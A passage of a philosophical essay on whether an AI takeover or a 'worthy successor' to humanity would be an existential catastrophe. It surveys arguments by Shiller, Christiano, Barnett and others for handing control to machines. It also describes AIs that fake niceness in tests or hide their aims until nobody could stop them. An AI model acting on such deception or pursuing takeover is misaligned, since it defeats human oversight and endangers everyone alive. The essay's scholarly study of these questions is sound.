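Under every definition except the simple one based on what is actually lost, the successor that delivers 1 is an existential catastrophe. Under the simple definition, the answer depends on what humans would have achieved, which nobody would ever find out. If they would have achieved 100, the takeover caused a loss of 99, but if they would have achieved nothing, it was a slight improvement.

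The definitions classify the successor that delivers 40 differently. For Greaves and for Cotton-Barratt and Ord it is only a setback, since a fifth is hardly a large fraction to lose. Measured against the best attainable future, the loss is 60 per cent, which meets a threshold of 50 per cent but not one of 90. Bostrom required a flawed realization to achieve only a small part of what was possible, and 40 out of 100 is not a small part. Ord, whom Convergence Analysis quotes on the threshold, leaves it vague but says that such a catastrophe destroys most of our potential and that "very little remains". This successor fits the first description but not the second, since 40 per cent remains. Aird would put such middling losses in a separate category, non-existential trajectory changes.

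The successor that delivers 80 raises expected value from 50 to 80 but permanently rules out the best future. Greaves requires a eucatastrophe to raise expected value by an amount comparable to what was there before, and she gives no way to decide whether an increase of 30 on top of 50 is comparable. The gambler in the last row leaves the best future possible, so nothing has been lost if potential is measured by the best attainable future, even though there is a nine-in-ten chance that everything will be lost. Measured by expected value, the loss is 80 per cent, which is a catastrophe if α is 50 per cent but not if α is 90 per cent. Lifland's figures would make a misaligned takeover worse than this gamble. If a takeover had a 95 per cent chance of being worthless and were otherwise perfect, its expected value would be 5, a loss of 90 per cent.

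All the verdicts based on expected value depend on how well humans would have done without a takeover. If their chance of success were 90 per cent instead of 50, the expected value of their future would be 90, and the successor that delivers 40 would lose more than half of it. If their chance were only 10 per cent, the same successor would quadruple the expected value and would presumably be a eucatastrophe. People who are pessimistic about humanity's prospects will therefore find it harder to regard any takeover as an existential catastrophe, even if they agree with others about what the machines would be like.

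The choice of threshold is admittedly arbitrary, but it affects what people ought to do if they follow maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Suppose they can hand the world to the successor that delivers 40. If that outcome doesn't count as a catastrophe, handing over raises the chance of an okay outcome from 50 per cent to 100, and maxipok recommends it even though expected value falls. Under a stricter threshold, the same outcome does count as a catastrophe, so handing over lowers the chance of an okay outcome from 50 per cent to zero, and maxipok forbids it.

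### Choosing a flawed successor

The successor in the example did not need to seize power. Ord divides permanent dystopias by whether the people in them want them. According to an EA Forum entry, none, some or most of the inhabitants may approve. The blogger Scott Alexander described a dystopia that no one wants. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks either rule. The system survives because the others would kill the first person to disobey.

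In a desired dystopia, most people approve of what has happened. Ord's examples include a world that never notices some serious injustice, a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion, and a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with something they don't realize is much less valuable, "such as machines incapable of feeling". People might replace themselves gradually, by delegating more of their work and decisions to computers. According to the EA Forum entry, the machines might also insist that they were conscious and that their lives were worth living.

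Such a replacement need not involve a sudden rise in deaths or any economic damage. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* explains that it might not even qualify as a global catastrophe under a common loose definition, which requires serious harm to human well-being across the world. It could still be an existential catastrophe, and the people who lived through it might never recognize it as one.

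This case is also hard for definitions based on expected value. Suppose people have good evidence that the machines they have built are conscious, and give this a probability of 90 per cent. They think the machines' future would be worth 80 if the machines are conscious and nothing if they are not. On their evidence, the replacement has an expected value of 0.9 × 80, or 72, compared with 50 if they carry on as before. They go ahead, but the machines are not conscious, so by their own valuation the future is worth nothing.

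On the evidence available at the time, handing over to these machines was a large gain, so by the definition Greaves prefers it was not an existential catastrophe. But the same event, described as handing over to machines that feel nothing, was one, because a future in their hands is worth nothing, regardless of what anyone believed. Waiting to learn the truth doesn't help, because a later discovery would only reveal the loss, like the discovery that the dictatorship was permanent.

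Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they mean objective probabilities. If the objective probability that a given machine is conscious is always either 0 or 1, the replacement was a catastrophe under both descriptions. But then nobody could apply the definition without first knowing which machines are conscious. To decide what to do, people would still have to rely on their evidence, and on that evidence the replacement carried a 10 per cent risk of losing everything.

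People also disagree about the values. The EA Forum entry notes that a world without consciousness may not be a catastrophe under an ethics focused on suffering, since nobody in it suffers.

### Are middling successors likely?

The dispute about thresholds would hardly matter if nearly every possible future were worth either almost nothing or close to 100. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill co-wrote, calls this claim Dichotomy and considers arguments that could support it.

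One argument is that rich people become generous. Each extra unit of wealth does less to satisfy a person's selfish wants, while spending on good causes loses its appeal more slowly. Someone who owned a galaxy and had even a weak wish to do good might therefore spend nearly all of it on doing good. But some selfish wants never run out. A person might want to live for as long as physics permits, or to collect star systems. Others would spend their galaxies on endless temples to a god who may not exist. A ruler who suspected that moral arguments would change his mind could also arrange never to hear them. The argument seems even weaker for machines, since the calculator doesn't have even a weak wish to do good.

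Another argument is that value may have a ceiling. On this view, the value of the future rises with the total well-being of everyone who ever lives but levels off as it approaches some maximum, so many futures would come close to the best. This fits the common intuition that, if we were guaranteed the common-sense utopia described earlier, it would be wrong to accept a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction for a chance at something even better.

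The essay replies that badness doesn't seem to have a matching limit. Ten times as many happy people may not make a wonderful world ten times better, but ten times as many people in agony could plausibly make a terrible world ten times worse. If so, futures could still be spread over the whole range from neutral to extremely bad, and successors could differ enormously in how much suffering they caused. It would also be hard to explain why the survival of civilization is worth the risk, because even a tiny chance that somebody would fill the roughly 10²² reachable star systems with suffering could outweigh a limited amount of good.

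Dichotomy could also be true if the best use of matter and energy were at least a thousand times better than nearly all the others people are likely to choose. A successor would then achieve almost nothing unless it aimed at exactly the right thing. Some evidence suggests that experiences do vary this much. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that preceded his epileptic fits. In one survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

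Other evidence suggests the opposite. Sensations of light, sound and weight tend to grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasant feelings may do the same. The essay also proposes a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years of feeling neither good nor bad. Few people would obviously be right to gamble, which suggests that the best possible experience is not a thousand times better than the best we know. But humans did not evolve to be happy, so other minds might have better experiences than we can imagine. The essay leaves the question open, which seems fair.

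Even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest, the future could have a middling value if different groups shared it. If humans and friendly machines control 40 per cent of the accessible stars and use them perfectly, while machines like the calculator control the rest, the future is worth about 40. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that such a division might last, because star systems are so far apart that even a weak owner could hold off a much stronger attacker. This outcome is more believable than a single successor that happens to be 40 per cent good, and hard to rule out on present knowledge.

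MacAskill had already separated the two ways of improving the future in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Forethought published in 2025. Surviving is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we do. The expected value of the future is their product. Machines that killed everyone and ran a worthless civilization for a billion years would count as a failure to survive, although in his earlier terms civilization would have continued. A successor that delivered 40 would count as survival with mediocre results.

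To see why MacAskill thinks the distinction matters, suppose that the chance of Surviving is 90 per cent and that surviving futures achieve, on average, 20 per cent of the best possible value. The expected value of the future is then 18 per cent of the best possible. Removing every existential risk would raise this to 20 per cent, while making every surviving future ideal would raise it to 90 per cent. According to Brobin's *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026), MacAskill argues that the best future is probably a very narrow target, which would make a low figure for Flourishing plausible. But more room for improvement does not make improvement easier. People have a fair idea of how to make a pandemic less likely, and much less idea of how to make a civilization a million years from now 1 per cent better.

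*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes that people who care about the long run should attend to "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. This threshold is also arbitrary, but much lower. In the example with an expected value of 50, it is 0.05, and accepting the successor that delivers 40 would lose 10, two hundred times the threshold. Accepting a successor can therefore be one of the worst mistakes anyone could make, even if the loss falls well short of an existential catastrophe.

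## When would a successor be worthy?

Moravec wrote of "a worthy successor" in 1994, and a species-neutral definition leaves room for one. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Belonging to a particular biological species has no value in itself.
2. What matters is that intelligent life from Earth realizes its potential for good futures.
3. Some possible non-human successor would realize that potential as well as humans would, or better.
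4. If such a successor took over, this would therefore not be an existential catastrophe.

Someone can accept that a worthy successor is possible and still expect every machine we are likely to build to be worthless. A takeover by a worthy successor could also still be terrible in other ways. If machines murdered eight billion people and then ran a splendid civilization for a billion years, they would have committed the worst crime in history without causing an existential catastrophe.

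Some writers go further and add a fifth step:

5. People may, or even should, hand the world over to such a successor.

This does not follow from the other four. Suppose you live alone in a large house, and your neighbour lives in a small one with her six children. The world might be no worse if she had your house, but she has no right to take it. Whether you ought to give it to her depends on what you would lose and whether she could live just as well somewhere else. An argument for handing over the world similarly needs premises about the rights of people now alive, what they would lose, and the alternatives, which include sharing the universe with the successor or waiting for a better one.

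### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller defends the fifth step in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, so that they can be conscious, fall in love and write novels. He also assumes that engineers will find it fairly easy to leave out human defects. People age, crave things they cannot have and treat each other cruelly because evolution shaped them to survive, whether or not they were happy.

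Shiller then adds the moral principle that we ought to make a sacrifice if it would bring later generations much larger gains in well-being, even if different people would then be born. He derives this from a principle that more people already accept, that we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. His example is global warming, where our choices about energy affect who meets whom and which children they have. The people who suffer from a hotter climate may therefore owe their existence to the decisions that caused it, but few of us think this excuses those decisions.

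Shiller thinks it is hard to separate a duty not to harm the future from a duty to improve it when our choice determines who will exist. We cannot make those people worse off than they would have been, because they would not have existed if we had chosen differently. The duty not to harm them must therefore be a duty not to choose the future with less well-being, which is also a duty to choose the future with more. He adds that most policies with large effects on the far future probably do some harm there, so people who accepted only the first duty and gave no weight to benefits might have to reject nearly all of them.

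Human lives fall well short of the best possible lives, and they use a lot of land, food and energy. Shiller concludes that once artificial creatures could live much better and use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as means of replacement. Humanity could gradually die out as people chose to have artificial children, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls replacement the good and decent thing to do, but he leaves open whether it is a duty and does not claim that anyone who has a baby does wrong.

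Some people think that struggle and failure make a life better. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial creatures the right amount of both, even gambling problems and insecurities that ruin most of their romances. He adds that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. Others would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller answers that it is probably easier to build a good mind from scratch than to repair ours, and that improved humans would still need to eat. He also expects artificial creatures to be more varied than humans, and says that if the human species is worth keeping for the sake of diversity, a few small communities would be enough.

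That last concession weakens the case for extinction. If a few villages of humans would use almost none of the successors' resources, the same may be true of a whole planet of humans. Shiller is considering how humans and successors would compete for the Earth's resources. On Bostrom's figures, a mature civilization would eventually control vastly more than one planet, so leaving the Earth to humans would take only a negligible share from the successors. Shiller's principle would then support creating the better beings without supporting human extinction.

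His plan also needs almost everyone to agree. If 1 per cent of today's population, about 80 million people, kept having children, only force could stop them from continuing the species indefinitely. Replacement may also be more than a small loss for somebody who badly wants human grandchildren.

Shiller acknowledges that readers may treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. They could say that we owe little to future generations, that human value is irreplaceable, or that nobody will ever be able to build artificial minds or know that they have. He finds it very reasonable to doubt that anyone could know this.

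### Successors as an insurance policy

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, want successors only if humanity is about to die out anyway. They hold that humans collectively have absolute value as conscious and rational beings. Following the philosopher Guy Kahane, they add that if nothing beyond the Earth has value, the end of life here might be the end of value in the universe. Runaway climate change or repeated epidemics of incurable viruses might leave time to create successors, but a nuclear war would not, unless people had already created some.

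Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to imitate her seriously ill daughter so well that it can take the girl's place if she dies. Humanoid robots could study particular people in this way and pick up their voices, knowledge, tastes and affections. The robots' makers could filter out antisocial tendencies. There would probably be too few robots to copy everyone, and people might disagree bitterly about what to preserve, so Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that an algorithm should help to choose.

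This proposal needs a much weaker premise than Shiller's. If the alternative is an empty planet, a successor does not have to do as well as humans, only better than nothing. Lavazza and Vilaça think that even robots without consciousness would meet this standard. Such robots might behave morally, whatever their motives, and they might restart life from chemicals and steer evolution towards beings like us.

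In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler worries that this plan accepts extinction too quickly, since people could spend the same effort on preventing it. He grants that preparing for the worst case is reasonable but doubts that the plan would work against a rogue superintelligence. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of artificial successors might stop one, but Erler points out that machines friendly and powerful enough to do that could presumably save humans too.

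They had also suggested that the rogue machine might itself be a tolerable heir, because humans created and educated it. They note that Cain killed his brother and still had both good and bad descendants. Erler thinks this is unlikely to apply to the machines people usually worry about, such as one that gives everybody cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. Its makers designed it as a tool, so there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities anyone would want in an heir.

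Erler's main doubt is about robots that feel nothing. Some philosophers think that a person survives as long as their memories, beliefs and desires continue in the right way. If those states do not require consciousness, the people the robots copied might, paradoxically, survive human extinction. Erler asks how many of us would want extra years as sleepwalkers, unaware of what we were doing, even if we finished an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also imagines a world of programs like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, that keep advancing science and culture without anyone being conscious of it. He doubts that either kind of existence would have much value.

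The sleepwalker example is persuasive if the robots are supposed to be valuable in themselves. It has less force if the hope is that they might bring back conscious life, because someone would then exist to read the novel. In that role, the robots would be more a means of restoring conscious life than successors, and their value would depend on whether they succeeded. Erler thinks the best version of the proposal is a project to build conscious machines that inherit our better qualities, but this raises Shiller's problem again of how anyone would know whether the project had worked.

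### Christiano's simulated strangers

A machine can deserve moral concern and still be a terrible choice to run the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano drew this distinction in 2018, when he asked which unaligned AIs (those that don't try to do what people want) we should be happy to see take over. If a machine can suffer, we have reason not to mistreat it, but the value of the distant future will depend much more on what the machine wants than on what it feels.

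Christiano feared that people would confuse the two questions, especially since developers will be able to make machines that seem sympathetic. Optimists compare AIs to children and say we should be glad to see their strange new art spread through the universe. Christiano thought it just as accurate to compare them to corporations, and imagined an automated PepsiCo filling the galaxies with its own version of maximizing profit.

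He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If the aligned AI's future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor must have an expected value of at least 90. This is much stricter than the test for avoiding an existential catastrophe. A successor worth 40 would fail, although its takeover can count as a setback rather than an existential catastrophe under definitions based on expected value.

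Christiano described a strategy, which he admitted was implausible, to argue that some unaligned AIs would be worthy successors. In it, people simulate the Earth on a computer and let evolution run, restarting it when necessary, until a civilization slightly less advanced than ours appears. They then show its members the real world and hand control of it to them. These simulated people would have no particular wish to do what we want. But if they arose in much the same way as we did, it is hard to see why their values would be much worse than ours.

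If every civilization followed this strategy, each would give up its own world and a simulated version of it would inherit another, so none would have to run the 10 per cent risk of extinction. But selfish civilizations would accept new worlds without giving up their own. Christiano therefore proposed testing the simulated people first and handing over our world only to those who would do the same for a civilization they had simulated. If one in ten passed, we would have to simulate ten times as many civilizations. The test also gives us a selfish reason to be generous, because we may be simulated people who are being tested now.

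Christiano calls the civilizations that pass the test "nice". *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a commentary written partly with GPT-4, points out that he does not define the word precisely and that a simulated civilization might fake niceness to win control. The experiment could also cause large-scale suffering, since people with human-level intelligence can probably feel something like pain even if they are simulated.

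Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even if he knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. His reason resembles Bostrom's case for keeping options open. People with an aligned AI could think for longer and hand over later, but they might never be able to take back control from a successor. He regarded a good unaligned successor as a fallback in case alignment proved too difficult. He guessed that the value of unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might make up for about 25 per cent of the expected value lost by building them, though he thought further reflection could move this estimate to zero or above 90 per cent.

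### Barnett's defence of unaligned machines

Matthew Barnett is more optimistic. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he takes the perspective of a total utilitarian, who counts everyone's happiness or satisfied preferences alike. From this perspective, a future with unaligned machines is worse only if it contains less well-being than a future with aligned ones, and not simply because the machines' goals differ from ours. Barnett suspects that many people expect it to contain less because they picture an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

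Barnett argues that even a paperclip-maker might enjoy making paperclips. People get conscious satisfaction from luxury wristwatches, and he does not think wanting a watch is significantly worthier than wanting a paperclip. He also does not think consciousness is rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness evolved more than once. Because developers train AIs largely on human writing, he expects unaligned AIs to have preferences similar to ours, if not exactly the same.

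Barnett also doubts that humans would use aligned machines to create much happiness. Few people are total utilitarians. People usually bring conscious creatures into the world for purposes other than happiness, such as meat, and most would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with computers full of happy minds. Barnett expects people with aligned machines to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. He concludes that alignment work might be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian.

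Barnett does not recommend a handover. He supports alignment work because an unaligned AI might kill everyone now alive, which he thinks would be terrible even if it counts for little when comparing futures that last billions of years. But he is reluctant to delay AI for safety, because people now alive would have to wait for its benefits. He cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which the extra wealth could be worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. That result holds only if extra wealth keeps improving people's lives to an unusual degree. If its benefits level off sooner, the acceptable risk in the model is much lower, unless AI also helps people live longer.

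One reader who works on AI safety objected to Barnett that most of the value of the future would come from people or machines that deliberately tried to create it. The reader argued that a computer designed to produce as much well-being as possible could produce far more than one that did ordinary economic work and happened to be conscious, and expected thoughtful humans to be better at creating value deliberately than unaligned AIs. Barnett answered that an AI's selfish happiness counts as much as anyone else's. This is true, but as the reader pointed out, someone who cares only about their own happiness has no reason to create billions of other happy minds.

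Another reader, Rohin, offered a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible values, of which humanity holds a thousand, including yours. An aligned AI gives each human value equal weight, so yours gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI picks S values at random from the million and weights them equally. The chance that it picks yours is S/1,000,000, and yours would then have a weight of 1/S:

S/1,000,000 × 1/S = 1/1,000,000

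However many values the unaligned AI picks, then, the expected weight of yours is a thousand times smaller than under the aligned AI.

Barnett asked whether the same reasoning should make us fear the next generation of humans, whose values we don't know either. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago, so it may not last. Rohin replied that he would worry somewhat about this, but less than about AIs, because he shares much more background with future humans.

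The factor of a thousand assumes that unaligned values are drawn at random, which Barnett denies. Suppose that an AI trained on human writing gives half its weight to values drawn from the human thousand and the other half to values drawn from the full million. Your values then get an expected weight of slightly more than 1/2,000, so the aligned AI is only about twice as good by your standards. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on whether an AI adopts the values described in its training data. Barnett concedes that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences.

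### Handing over to machines that philosophize

Some people now defend succession under Moravec's name for it. Daniel Faggella has a podcast series called "Worthy Successor" about posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future. He says such a successor would have more capability and intelligence, among other qualities. One guest was the astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. According to The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Rees thinks the true tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse and potent future, rather than losing our species. The title makes his support conditional on consciousness. One reader of Barnett's essay also lists Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, among the few prominent thinkers who seem indifferent to which species controls the future.

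Critics call this way of thinking "successionism". A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a post that treats it as an ideology, agreed that many versions are obviously bad but objected to ruling out all of them. The commenter argued that anyone who explains what makes a future valuable has to allow that something other than humans might provide more of that value, unless they make being human part of the explanation.

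Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, gives a more detailed plan in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought. The blogger thinks people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason carefully about ethics and revise their values when they find good reasons to. Such AIs could be wiser, kinder and faster than any human government. They should pursue whatever is objectively good, if anything is, and otherwise a fair compromise between the moral views people would hold after ideal reflection.

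The blogger Bentham's Bulldog bases the case on a comparison of three futures. In an optimal world, the right values guide everything. In a compromise world, reasonable moral views share control, so a view that 30 per cent of people would hold after reflection gets 30 per cent of the votes. In an unguided world, nobody specifically aims at the good, much as now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise. The blogger expects an unguided world if there is no handover.

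If those guesses are right, human control would lose more than 99 per cent of the possible value. If that loss became permanent, it would be a flawed realization in Bostrom's sense, so a future in which humans stayed in charge would be an existential catastrophe.

Few people are likely to share these guesses unless they already think humans are very bad at ethics. Bentham's Bulldog points out that every past society made terrible moral mistakes, and that hardly anyone today has thought about the suffering of wild animals. People might similarly neglect digital minds, which could vastly outnumber them. The right answer may also be easy to miss. Some philosophers want the largest total of well-being, while others think an extra life improves the world only if it is happy enough. If the largest total came from enormous numbers of barely happy lives, the second group could consider the first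 group's ideal world actively bad.

The plan is meant to respect the people who would lose power. Governments could give political rights to digital minds, which would gradually come to outvote humans without a coup. Humans could also keep the solar system, while AIs decided what to do with the rest of space. Bentham's Bulldog considers it a worse injustice to deny all those digital minds a say. This depends on the digital minds being conscious or mattering for some other reason. Otherwise, the reform would give control to voters with no interests of their own.

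Bentham's Bulldog also opposes a permanent human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But there is no agreed way to tell who has won an argument in ethics, whereas anyone can see who has won a chess game. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this difficulty and leaves it for a follow-up essay.

### Checking a successor in advance

Most of these criteria are reasonable, but people would have to apply them before giving up control:

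| Criterion | How people might check it | Why the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Great capability and intelligence | Set it hard tasks | The calculator that destroys the solar system would pass |
| Consciousness | Ask it about its inner life | It could learn convincing answers from human writing |
| Much better lives than ours | Study how it lives and what it reports | The reports mean little unless it is conscious |
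| Niceness towards others | Watch what it does in a simulated world | It might realize that it is in a test |
| No hidden aims | Give it chances to misbehave and inspect its workings | It might wait until nobody could stop it |
| Skill at moral philosophy | Ask professional philosophers to judge | They may not recognize work much better than their own |
| Willingness to revise its values | See whether good arguments change its mind | It might stop listening once it had power |
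| Good judgement | Let it run a company first | Running a company is very different from running the world |

Capability is the easiest of these to test but the least useful for judging whether a successor would be worthy. Consciousness matters much more to Shiller and Erler, but the tests for it are poor. In a 2017 test by Schneider and Turner, examiners ask a machine whether it thinks of itself as something other than its physical self and how it understands ideas such as reincarnation or swapping bodies. Lavazza and Vilaça expect that advanced language models could easily pass this test unless developers restricted their training. Shiller argues that if artificial neurons do the same work as ours and produce the same behaviour, we would have considerable reason to think the experiences are the same. That argument would give stronger support for consciousness in a close copy of a human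 brain than in a chatbot with a very different design.

To check for hidden aims, Bentham's Bulldog wants either consistently good behaviour in important situations where an AI could misbehave, or research that reveals its motives directly. The blogger is confident that people will eventually know whether they have succeeded, because in 500 years "we'll either know if we've solved alignment or be dead". Waiting to find out is useless for deciding whether to hand over control, because everyone would die if alignment had failed. Survival would not show that the successor was worthy either, since an AI might treat humans well but waste every other galaxy.

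Moral philosophy is even harder to check. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that sometimes hold moral views that people do not. If such an AI recommended something that sounds monstrous, people would find it hard to tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or gone wrong. The blogger suggests getting good evidence of the AI's philosophical ability and then asking it whether its values are objectively correct, but the answer would be only as reliable as that evidence.

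Even a fairly accurate test can mislead if worthy successors are rare. Suppose one candidate in ten is worthy, and a test passes 95 per cent of the worthy ones and 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 candidates, 95 worthy and 90 unworthy ones would pass, so a candidate that passed would have only about a 51 per cent chance of being worthy. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise this to about 91 per cent. But the tests might not be independent, because a machine that can fool one may well be able to fool the other.

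A gradual, reversible handover would be safer. Bentham's Bulldog recommends a period in which humans make the important decisions with advice from AIs. If the handover happens early, the blogger would also like a legal procedure, similar to a constitutional convention, for humans to take back control. The blogger adds that human control can become irreversible too, since people have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

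A right to take back control would be valuable if a well-meaning successor turned out to be less wise than people had hoped. It would help much less against a successor that had only pretended to be worthy, because the right works only if the successor agrees to give up power.

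## Objections to leaving the human species out of the definition

Many people would not want a machine to replace them, even if it passed every test of a worthy successor. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* argues that people who think about the distant future have neglected the obvious goal of keeping humanity human. Under Bostrom's definition, this goal has no value of its own, and achieving it permanently might even be an existential catastrophe.

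### Loyalty to one's own kind

Bostrom left the species out because he saw no reason to think that a biological category matches what we ought to value. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, defends valuing human beings because they are human. He argues mainly against Peter Singer, who calls this "speciesism", a prejudice comparable to racism. Singer thinks the seriousness of killing should depend on mental powers such as self-awareness, which some individuals have and others lack. Williams points out that when we hear there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking how self-aware they are.

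Williams also asks why self-awareness should matter more than species. One possible answer is that a universe with intelligence and culture is better than one without them, but insects are amazing too, and nobody is judging the universe from outside. If there is no cosmic point of view, humans are neither important nor unimportant from it. They are important to us, and Williams thinks we need no further reason to favor them. His argument also threatens the idea of potential, since on this view a transhumanist who wants to fill the galaxy with blissful minds is only expressing what matters to some humans.

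Williams ends with a story about aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species causes trouble, and they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate on principle, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams then supposes that the aliens decide this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Collaborators who trust only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If they hesitated, they could not rule out that their hesitation was another selfish prejudice. Williams writes that the only question left is which side you are on.

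Williams compares the humans who resist the aliens to Basques defending their culture, who can be loyal to it without believing it is the best in the world. If the aliens were machines that people had built, the dispute would be about a worthy successor. A human could resist the machines out of similar loyalty, without believing that humans would run the universe better.

This comparison also suggests a reply, since the Basque may admit that the world would go on well enough without his language, even though he would grieve its loss. Similarly, someone could fight for humanity to the end and still think that a good future would follow its defeat. Bostrom's definition concerns only how good the future is, so accepting it does not commit anyone to a side. Williams would presumably ask who is to judge that future good, and a defender of the definition has to believe that this question has an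 answer.

In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who makes much the same point as Bostrom. Savulescu says being human is only a matter of having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed, and that neither matters morally. He imagines discovering that half the people around us have always been made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species does not matter to us.

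Grau agrees that we wouldn't mind, but he thinks this is because we would still consider our silicon neighbours human. The ordinary idea of a human being is much older than genetics and does not depend on it. This is a good answer to Savulescu, but it brings Williams's view closer to Bostrom's. If silicon people who have always lived among us are human in the sense that matters, then people who gradually replaced their brains with artificial parts might be human too. Loyalty would still exclude machines that had never shared a life with us, however admirable they were.

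Even then, surrender and war need not be the only options. Williams notes that two species could share moral principles and still be too different to live together. The best they could do might be to live far apart and agree not to attack each other. That would fit the proposal, described earlier, that humans keep the solar system and leave the rest of space to AIs.

### The human future as a shared project

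The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, quoted at length in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025), thinks that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. If humans died out, we would lose singing, dancing, friendships, family parties and good jokes. Scheffler also argues that many people who knew the end was near would become despondent and lose interest in much of what makes their lives worth living. For example, someone compiling a dictionary that will take sixty years has little reason to continue if nobody will be around to use it.

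The dictionary would be worth finishing if machines were going to read and update it, so this reason for caring about survival extends to some successors. Dancing and family parties are harder to hand on to beings without bodies or families. Even when successors could provide a substitute, it might not be what we wanted. Someone who loves a particular body of songs wants people to keep singing them, and would not be satisfied if better songs replaced them all. Bostrom's definition is based on comparing the value of whole futures, so replacing what we love with something of equal value does not count as a loss.

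Robert Adams, another philosopher, describes the future of humanity as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects, that people generally share. In a passage that Bostrom quotes in his 2013 article, Adams includes the search for knowledge, the hope of a more just and peaceful society, the arts and traditions of particular cultures, and our interest in the lives of our children and grandchildren. He thinks the course of history and its connection with the past matter, as well as what happens at each moment. In the same way, a person cares about the shape of her whole life as well as how pleasant each day is.

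Bostrom cites Adams in support, because an existential catastrophe would end this project or leave it little room to develop. But a future that Bostrom's definition counts as a success could also end the project. Suppose machines erase every record of the human past and then build a magnificent civilization, with science and art that owe nothing to ours. Intelligent life from Earth would have survived and would be realizing its potential. Adams would still have good reason to mourn, because nobody would be carrying on what people had begun.

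Adams does not seem to require human heirs. He says that beings from another planet who understood the human project would owe it respect, so its value does not depend entirely on belonging to the species. Machines that knew our history, took up our unsolved problems and went on arguing about justice could continue much of the project. The hope for grandchildren would be the hardest part to continue, unless people came to think of the machines as their descendants.

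His view therefore allows successors that are not *Homo sapiens*, but it is stricter than Bostrom's definition in requiring them to continue what humans started. The calculator that dismantles the solar system would not qualify, even though it came from Earth, because it would have no interest in Earth's history.

### The people now alive

In 2015, Torres described a scenario that is awkward for the definition. The first person to upload his mind is a religious extremist, who copies himself until there is a society of such minds. They improve themselves until they are as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above guinea pigs. They quickly destroy humanity, then settle the universe, invent technological marvels and "generally live happily ever after".

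Torres calls this the problem of bad extinction. Intelligent life from Earth has survived, and by a transhumanist's measure it has realized its potential. The 2002 definition therefore implies that no existential catastrophe has occurred, although every human has been killed. The problem remains even if one doubts that a universe full of copies of one extremist would be so good, because the example could instead make the killers varied and cultured.

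The natural reply is that an act can be terrible without causing an existential catastrophe, so placing it outside the definition does not excuse it. Bostrom always allowed for other moral objectives. In the 2013 article, he argues that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, killing everybody is presumably wrong too, though he says in a note that it would at least be impartial.

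This reply works only if the other wrongs count for enough. Bostrom estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, even if nobody settles space. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million, lives on average. The deaths of the eight billion people now alive would amount to less than a millionth of the lives at stake. If everything is weighed on one scale, the murder of everyone on Earth would be a small loss if it secured a good future.

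Most people would say that the deaths of eight billion people cannot be weighed against the value of a better civilization, and that nobody may kill them to make room for one. Bostrom offers his figures to help people decide how to do good, not as permission to kill. But a strict utilitarian judges murder only by its consequences and would have to object to the killing on that basis, for example by arguing that murderous machines are unlikely to create a good future. Anyone who wants a firmer objection has to accept that some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences.

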